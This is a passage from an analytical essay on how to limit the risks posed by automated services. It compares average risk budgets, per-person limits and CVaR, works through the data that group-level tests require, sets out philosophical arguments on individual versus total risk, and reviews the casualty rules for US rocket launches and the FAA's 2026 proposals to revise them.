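which is the average risk. Since X can take only two values, p determines its whole distribution. The even arrangement and the concentrated one both have p = 1 in 100,000, so any measure calculated from the distribution of X must give them the same score.

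For CVaR, that score is min(1, p/α), as *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) shows for the error rate of a classifier.

| | Everyone at equal risk | All risk on class B |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| CVaR of outcomes at 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| CVaR over people at 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The two measures differ because CVaR over people averages over each person's chances before selecting the worst-off people, whereas CVaR of outcomes selects the worst results, which are the deaths, without averaging first.

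Limiting the CVaR of outcomes to L is the same as limiting average risk to αL. With α at 1% and L at 1 in 10,000, the budget falls to one expected death a year. This is the earlier remedy of tightening the average budget until class B's mean risk meets the limit, and it has the same drawbacks.

Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, shows how many other measures fail in the same way. For any function f of a yes-or-no loss X,

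E[f(X)] = f(0) + p(f(1) − f(0)),

so changing f only rescales the average. Holland proves that a policy with the lowest error rate is also optimal under CVaR, under quantiles, under exponential weighting of large losses, and under methods that guard against the worst distribution close to the observed one. A chance constraint, as the first section showed, is equivalent to the average budget in this case too.

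These measures are useful when costs vary in size. In a simulated navigation task, Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared an agent that limited only its average cost with one that penalised cost above the budget. The first sometimes exceeded twice its budget, while the second almost never went over and gave up relatively little reward.

But even when losses vary in size, CVaR can reduce to a rescaled average. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) uses the fact that when the chance of any loss is below α, CVaR equals the expected loss divided by α. If fewer than 1% of taxi rides involve any harm, a hundred bruises and one injury with a hundred times the loss of a bruise give the same CVaR at 1%.

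A distribution over episodes also doesn't show whether bad episodes keep happening to the same people. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges a similar limitation over time, since its measure does not distinguish isolated costly periods from clusters of them. For harms that a person can suffer repeatedly, such as bad advice from a chatbot, an operator can add up each user's costs over the year before applying CVaR. If a few users receive most of the bad advice, their totals will stand out. Adding up deaths per person reveals nothing new, because each person can die only once.

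### How much data each group needs

To enforce a group limit, the operator has to show that the group meets it. The 30,000 death-free person-years mentioned earlier follow from a short calculation. If a group's true risk is p a year, the chance of observing no deaths in n person-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when p equals the limit:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 20 / 0.0001 ≈ 30,000.

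A single death raises the requirement to about 47,000 person-years, and two deaths raise it to about 63,000.

Safe groups will often fail this test. If a group's true risk is half the limit, there is only a 22% chance that 30,000 person-years will pass without a death. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. An operator who wants to pass reliably therefore needs either much more data or a risk far below the limit.

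A service with a million users collects enough data in a year for at most 33 separate groups of 30,000 people. Class B would need three years of data, and a group of 100 people would need 300 years.

Testing many groups also increases the chance that at least one will pass by luck. If the operator wants 95% confidence in all the results together, the simplest correction replaces ln 20 with ln(20 × number of groups). Each group then needs about 65,000 person-years if there are 33 groups, and about 170,000 if there are a million.

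Eaton and colleagues' sampling requirement also grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, because every episode provides information about all of them. But the requirement applies to each group's total. An error that is small compared with the population's total may be large when divided among the members of a small group, so estimating their mean risk still requires data from them.

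CVaR over people needs only one test, but most of the data do not count towards it. At α = 1%, the 30,000 person-years must come from the 1% of people whom the model ranks worst, so the whole population has to supply three million. Cai and colleagues prove that a factor of 1/α is unavoidable in the worst case when estimating a tail average instead of an ordinary mean.

These figures also assume that the policy stays the same while the data accumulate. Cai and colleagues require new reference data each time their agents adopt a change, because the old data came from a different agent. Class B's record would take three years to accumulate, but Waymo changed how its cars behaved around school buses twice in about three months, first with the faulty release and then with its correction.

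## Objections to per-person limits and the case for a limit on total harm beside them

Even if an operator could show that nobody's risk of being killed by its service exceeded 1 in 10,000 a year, the service could still kill an average of 100 people a year with a million customers and 1,000 with ten million. A per-person limit does not cap the expected total, because that also depends on the number of customers.

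In the two-class example, the limit alone does not restrict fast mode for class A, whose members would face only a fifth of the permitted risk. The optimiser gives all 990,000 of them fast mode all year, which causes 19.8 expected deaths. It gives class B fast mode a tenth of the time, which causes one more, bringing the total to 20.8, more than twice the average budget. The benefit is 1,090,000 units, so an operator would prefer this rule even to the budget alone, which yields 1,000,000. Adding the budget to the limit would prevent 10.8 expected deaths a year but reduce the benefit by 540,000 units, or 50,000 units per death prevented. An operator who considers only individual risks never has to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

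### Adler's case against individual-risk tests

The legal scholar Matthew Adler has criticised American agencies for relying heavily on individual risk. His *Why De Minimis?* (2007) lists some of the agencies' tests.

| Agency and subject | Whose risk it considers | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), air pollutants | The most exposed person | 1 in a million added lifetime risk of cancer |
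| EPA, abandoned waste sites | A person with "reasonable maximum exposure" | 1 in a million added lifetime risk of cancer |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), carcinogens at work | A worker exposed for an entire working life | 1 in 1,000 added lifetime risk of cancer |
| Food and Drug Administration, some food additives | A consumer at the 90th percentile of intake | 1 in a million added lifetime risk of cancer |
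| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reactor accidents | The average person living nearby | 1 in 2 million a year of prompt death |

None of these tests depends on the number of people exposed. Suppose an additive gives each of 340 million consumers a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million, while a waste site gives each of 50 residents a risk of 1 in 100,000. The additive passes even though it causes about 340 cancers over the consumers' lifetimes, while the site fails even though 2,000 such sites would cause only one cancer in total. Adler argued in 2005 that regulators should instead use the expected number of deaths, or another measure that grows with the exposed population.

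Adler also objects to the kind of probability the agencies use. Their figures are frequencies within a class of similar people, which brings back the difficulty of choosing the class. He would rather have regulators use degrees of belief that take account of everything they know, including their doubts about which scientific model is right.

By 2007 Adler's scepticism extended to low-probability thresholds in general. He argued that a perfectly rational and conscientious regulator would have little reason to use one, whether or not that regulator judged policies by their consequences. Real regulators have limited time, and a threshold may save them from analysing every tiny risk, but in his view nobody had worked out which thresholds save enough effort to justify the mistakes they cause. A fixed number might also make it easier to catch officials who break the rules, but checking compliance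 requires a risk assessment, which experts can also dispute.

Most of these thresholds are floors, below which an agency may leave a risk alone. The 1 in 10,000 limit is a ceiling, and a regulator that sets a ceiling neglects the number of people exposed only if it has no other rule for the risks below it. HSE also requires operators to reduce those risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

### What one person can reasonably object to

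Defenders of a ceiling can accept Adler's arithmetic, because they see the ceiling as something the regulator owes to each person, not as a way to minimise deaths.

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) sets out contractualism, the best-known theory of this kind. It holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may reject a principle only for reasons that apply to some individual, so a million people's small gains cannot be added together to outweigh one person's serious complaint. If taxis endanger a resident so that passengers can each save a minute, a contractualist compares her loss with one passenger's minute, however many passengers there are.

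Johann Frick applied the theory to risk in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In his example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. A second would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of perfect health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Frick argues that the second is permissible because it offers every child the better prospect, so no child has a good objection in advance. A third vaccine would fully protect all but 1,000 children, identified in advance by their genes, for whom it would certainly fail. The expected number of deaths is the same as with the second, but those 1,000 children have an overwhelming objection, since they would die so that others could avoid a limp. A limit on individual risk can allow the second vaccine and forbid the third, whereas an average budget treats them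 alike.

Sven Ove Hansson, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), begins with a right not to have others put one at risk. Because a strict version would make social life impossible, he allows an exception if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. A resident endangered by taxis might have no complaint if she rides in them too, or if her neighbours bear comparable risks for her benefit.

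These arguments explain why an individual's risk matters separately from the total, but they don't show that the limit should be 1 in 10,000. Whether someone can reasonably object depends on what she gains and what the alternatives are. A pedestrian who faces a risk of 1 in 20,000 and gains nothing may have a stronger objection than a passenger who faces a risk of 1 in 5,000 and gains a great deal.

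They also do not solve the problem of numbers. If a billion people each gained enough to accept a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, nobody would have an objection in advance, but about 100,000 people would die each year. Frick himself treats contractualism as an account of only part of morality, which leaves room for concern about the total. So one can accept the contractualist case for a per-person limit and still want a limit on total harm as well.

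### Compliance by spreading the risk

Suppose a maintenance task carries a 2 in 1,000 risk of death for someone who does it all year. A single full-time worker would face twice HSE's limit for workers. If four people share the work equally, each faces a risk of 1 in 2,000, which is half the limit. The employer now complies, but the task is no safer and the expected number of deaths is still 0.002 a year.

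HSE prevents the simplest version of this manoeuvre by assessing the risk to a hypothetical person. If that person is assumed to do the task full time, the assessed risk stays at 2 in 1,000 however many people share the work. HSE also expects good-practice precautions to be in place for any length of exposure. For example, a machine with dangerous moving parts needs its guard even if somebody uses it for only a few minutes.

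The defence depends on the assessor's scenario, though. If every worker spends a quarter of the year on the task and the rest at a desk, an assessor could fairly define the hypothetical worker that way, and the arrangement would pass.

An automated system can also spread risk by changing where it operates. Suppose that taxis driving fast through a neighbourhood of 1,000 people would kill one resident a year on average, a risk of 1 in 1,000 each. If the taxis divide the same amount of fast driving equally among ten such neighbourhoods, the risk to a hypothetical resident who never leaves home falls to 1 in 10,000. Assuming that she is always at home does not prevent this fall, because the taxis pass her house a tenth as often. The service now meets the public limit but still kills one resident a year on average.

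Radiation protection deals with rotation by tracking collective dose as well as individual dose. Suppose a repair would expose one worker to 40 millisieverts, twice the usual annual limit for a British radiation worker. Four workers could share it at 10 millisieverts each, which is within the limit, but the collective dose would still be 40 person-millisieverts, and it might even rise because each worker also receives some radiation on the way in and out. If cancer risk is proportional to dose, as radiation protection specialists normally assume, the expected number of cancers depends on the collective dose. A manager who has to keep both figures down gains nothing from rotation unless the individual limit requires it.

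ICRP's 2007 recommendations warn against using collective dose to predict deaths from tiny doses across huge populations, because nobody knows how accurate the rule that risk is proportional to dose is at such levels. Total expected harm has a similar weakness if the estimates behind it are poor, because an error too small to notice in one person's risk can become an error of many deaths when multiplied across a million people.

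Spreading risk across ten neighbourhoods can be a real improvement, because it is fairer than leaving one to bear it all. But an operator bound only by a per-person limit can keep adding neighbourhoods until it covers the whole city, with one more expected death a year for each group of ten. A limit on total harm would count the risk to the added neighbourhoods in full.

### The price of protecting the most exposed

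Protecting the most exposed person can be expensive because so few people may share that risk. In the earlier example of a resident at ten times the public limit, the £20,000-a-year precaution costs about £22 million per death avoided, compared with HSE's valuation of £1 million.

Clean-ups of American waste sites provide evidence on a larger scale. A site can fail EPA's test even if hardly anyone lives near it. In a 1999 study of 150 sites, James Hamilton and Kip Viscusi estimated that cleaning up most of them would avert fewer than 0.1 cases of cancer per site, at a cost of more than $100 million per case.

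That finding has limited bearing on a British-style ceiling. A lifetime risk of 1 in a million, spread over 70 years, is about 1 in 70 million a year, which is about 7,000 times lower than HSE's limit for the public. Removing risks that small will usually cost a great deal per cancer avoided. OSHA's threshold of 1 in 1,000 over a 45-year working life is closer to British practice, but it is about 1 in 45,000 a year, compared with HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers. A British-style ceiling applies to far larger individual risks, so each person it protects accounts for more of the expected harm.

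The objection is harder to answer in the two-class example, where adding the per-person limit to the average budget reduces total benefit by 450,000 units and saves no lives. No value placed on avoiding a death could therefore justify adding it.

Members of class B might not want the protection. If they receive the benefit themselves and value their own lives at less than 100,000 units, they would choose fast mode, a point made in the utilitarian defence. Hansson's condition that the system should work to the exposed person's advantage would favour letting them accept the higher risk if they understood it. The objection is much weaker for the residents on the shortcut, who give up nothing when the limit protects them.

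### Equal risks and multiple deaths

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney identified a different difficulty in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), which proves that a preference for equal risks conflicts with a wish to avoid catastrophes. The conflict arises with as few as two people, if their risks are independent.

| Risks to the two people | Chance of no deaths | Chance of one death | Chance of two deaths |
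|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but equal risks create a chance that both people die. If the risks are ½ + d and ½ − d, that chance is ¼ − d², which is highest when the risks are equal.

Now suppose a regulator judges outcomes only by the number of deaths, and write u(n) for the value of an outcome with n deaths. Preferring equal risks means

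¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1), which simplifies to u(0) + u(2) > 2u(1).

The regulator must therefore prefer an even chance of zero or two deaths to one certain death. Keeney calls such a utility function "risk prone". Someone averse to catastrophes has the opposite preference, so a regulator who looks only at the death toll can't hold both preferences. Keeney also points out that neither average risk nor the expected number of deaths promotes equity, which is the weakness of an average budget.

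The conflict almost disappears when many people face small risks. If deaths are independent, the variance of the yearly toll is

Σ rᵢ(1 − rᵢ) = Σ rᵢ − Σ rᵢ².

In the two-class example, the variance is 9.9999 when everyone faces the same risk and 9.99 when class B bears all of it. The standard deviations differ by about 0.05%, so equal risk makes an unusually bad year only very slightly more likely.

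A short paper in the same journal, *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, tested which preference people have. It compared the certain death of one unidentified person among N with independent risks of 1/N for all N people. For a large N, the independent risks leave a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that at least two people do. Most respondents showed catastrophe aversion. But if the victim is equally likely to be anyone, each person's risk is 1/N under both options, so a per-person limit would not favour either. The result is evidence that people dislike multiple deaths, but only weak evidence about whether they want a limit on individual risk. Later evidence points more against catastrophe aversion than in favour of it.

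A regulator can also escape Keeney's dilemma by valuing people's chances as well as the death toll. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2012) compare standard cost-benefit analysis with three other ways of valuing risk reductions, including ex ante prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people with low expected well-being. For example, a regulator could count survival as 1 and death as 0, then add the square roots of two people's chances of survival. A 50% risk for each person scores √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41, while certain death for one and no risk for the other scores 1. This regulator prefers equal risks without having to prefer a gamble on the number of deaths.

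But the score would be the same if the two people always lived or died together. Individual risks don't show whether deaths will coincide, which matters for automated systems because a single software release may serve everybody. Suppose a release has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a fault that would kill all million users. Everyone's annual risk is 1 in 100,000 and ten deaths are expected per year, so the release satisfies both the per-person limit and the average budget. The regulator needs a rule about single events to exclude it. HSE's rule for major industrial hazards treats an accident that would kill 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

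### Both limits in one rule

The American rules for rocket launches restrict single events as well as individual and total risk. They count serious injuries as well as deaths. The eCFR text has separate limits for the general public and for "neighboring operations personnel", who have to work at or near the site during someone else's launch.

| Limit for each launch | General public | Neighbouring operations personnel |
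|---|---|---|
| Expected casualties in the whole group | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Probability of casualty for any one person | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Number of people at the individual limit who use up the total | 100 | 20 |

The last row is the first divided by the second, so for the public, the total limit is exceeded once more than 100 people are at the individual limit. At a remote site with 20 ranchers nearby, the individual limit is stricter, because even if all 20 were at their limit, the total would be only a fifth of what the rule allows. On a route that exposes half a million people, the total limit is stricter. Their average risk can be at most 1 in 5 billion, although a few of them may still face up to 1 in a million.

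Both limits would allow a flight with a 1 in a million chance of a failure that injures or kills everyone in a crowd of 100. Each person's risk would be exactly 1 in a million, and the expected total would be 0.0001 casualties. A further requirement makes operators guard against such "high consequence events". One way to comply is to show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened. The failure in this example would cause 100 casualties, which is 100,000 times that figure, so the operator would instead need a system to abort the flight or a vehicle with enough proven reliability.

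Each of these limits applies to a single launch. A resident exposed to the maximum individual risk from each of 100 launches in a year would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a casualty that year. Novelly (2026), in *US moves to cut more rocket launch regs*, reports that the United States had 217 commercial launches in 2025 and that the government is aiming for 10,000 federally licensed launches a year by 2035. If every launch carried the maximum public risk allowed, expected public casualties would rise from about one in 46 years to one a year, even if every operator complied with the limits.

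### Proposals to revise the launch criteria

Until June 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let no more than 6,412 aircraft a year pass through the outer parts of the airspace around launches, where the risk is higher than the agency would normally tolerate. Head (2026) reports in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris under new policy* that this cap gave 95% confidence that falling debris would cause no fatal accident in 80 years. The FAA has removed the cap but still bars all aircraft from the most dangerous parts of that airspace.

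The old figures imply a risk of almost exactly 1 in 10 million per flight. A 95% chance of no accident in 80 years corresponds to −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.051 expected accidents, or 0.00064 a year, divided among 6,412 flights a year. If ten times as many aircraft now passed through, with each flight no more dangerous than before, the chance of 80 years without an accident would fall from 95% to about 60%.

The limits for people on the ground also face objections. The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation Report* (2026), written by members from industry and government, asks the agency to consider raising them. It argues that the current limits follow figures that federal launch ranges adopted more than 15 years ago, and that they may make inland launches impractical. The FAA has also required operators to count the risk to more ships without raising the limit on total risk, so some flights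 that complied with the old rules may fail the new ones. The committee adds that strict limits over land cause launches from Cape Canaveral to fly over the same stretches of ocean, which concentrates risk there.

As an alternative, the FAA suggested to the committee an annual risk budget for the whole industry, with a limit for each mission based on its capability, such as the mass it can carry to low Earth orbit. Some members were interested, but the committee did not agree unanimously on any approach. An annual budget would stop total harm from growing with the number of launches. But allotting more risk to more capable missions resembles the optimiser's rule of allocating risk where it brings the most benefit, so people who live under the routes of the largest rockets would still need the individual limit.

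The formal proposals that followed have been narrower. Five in October 2026 mainly concerned electronic applications and duplicate safety analyses, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions to Accelerate Commercial Space Licensing*. Three more in November, described in Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026), concern high consequence events and leave the individual and collective limits unchanged. One would let operators address uncontrolled reentry from orbit by showing that the vehicle would break into pieces too small to cause multiple casualties. The FAA reasons that, if the flight meets the collective limit, the debris would scatter so widely that separate fragments would be unlikely to hit several people. Another would let operators turn off the abort system for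 one phase of a flight and turn it back on for a later one.

The third November proposal concerns the rule that expected casualties must not exceed 0.01 after a failure that sends a rocket off course. Some applicants have calculated this figure separately for aborted flights and stray flights, and the FAA wants a single average of the two. Suppose the abort system works nine times in ten, leaving 0.001 expected casualties, and the remaining flights stray, leaving 0.08. If the average weights each outcome by its probability, the result is 0.0089, which passes even though the stray flights alone are at eight times the limit.

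A proposal that the US Department of Transportation planned to publish on 7 December would, Novelly reports, remove launch companies' own staff from a required assessment of harm from debris, "so it covers only the general public". An operator could then pass the assessment more easily without making anyone safer, much as the average risk at a British nuclear plant depended on whether one counted the contractors. The public has 30 days to comment, and the department plans a larger overhaul of the launch rules in 2027, according to its *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*.
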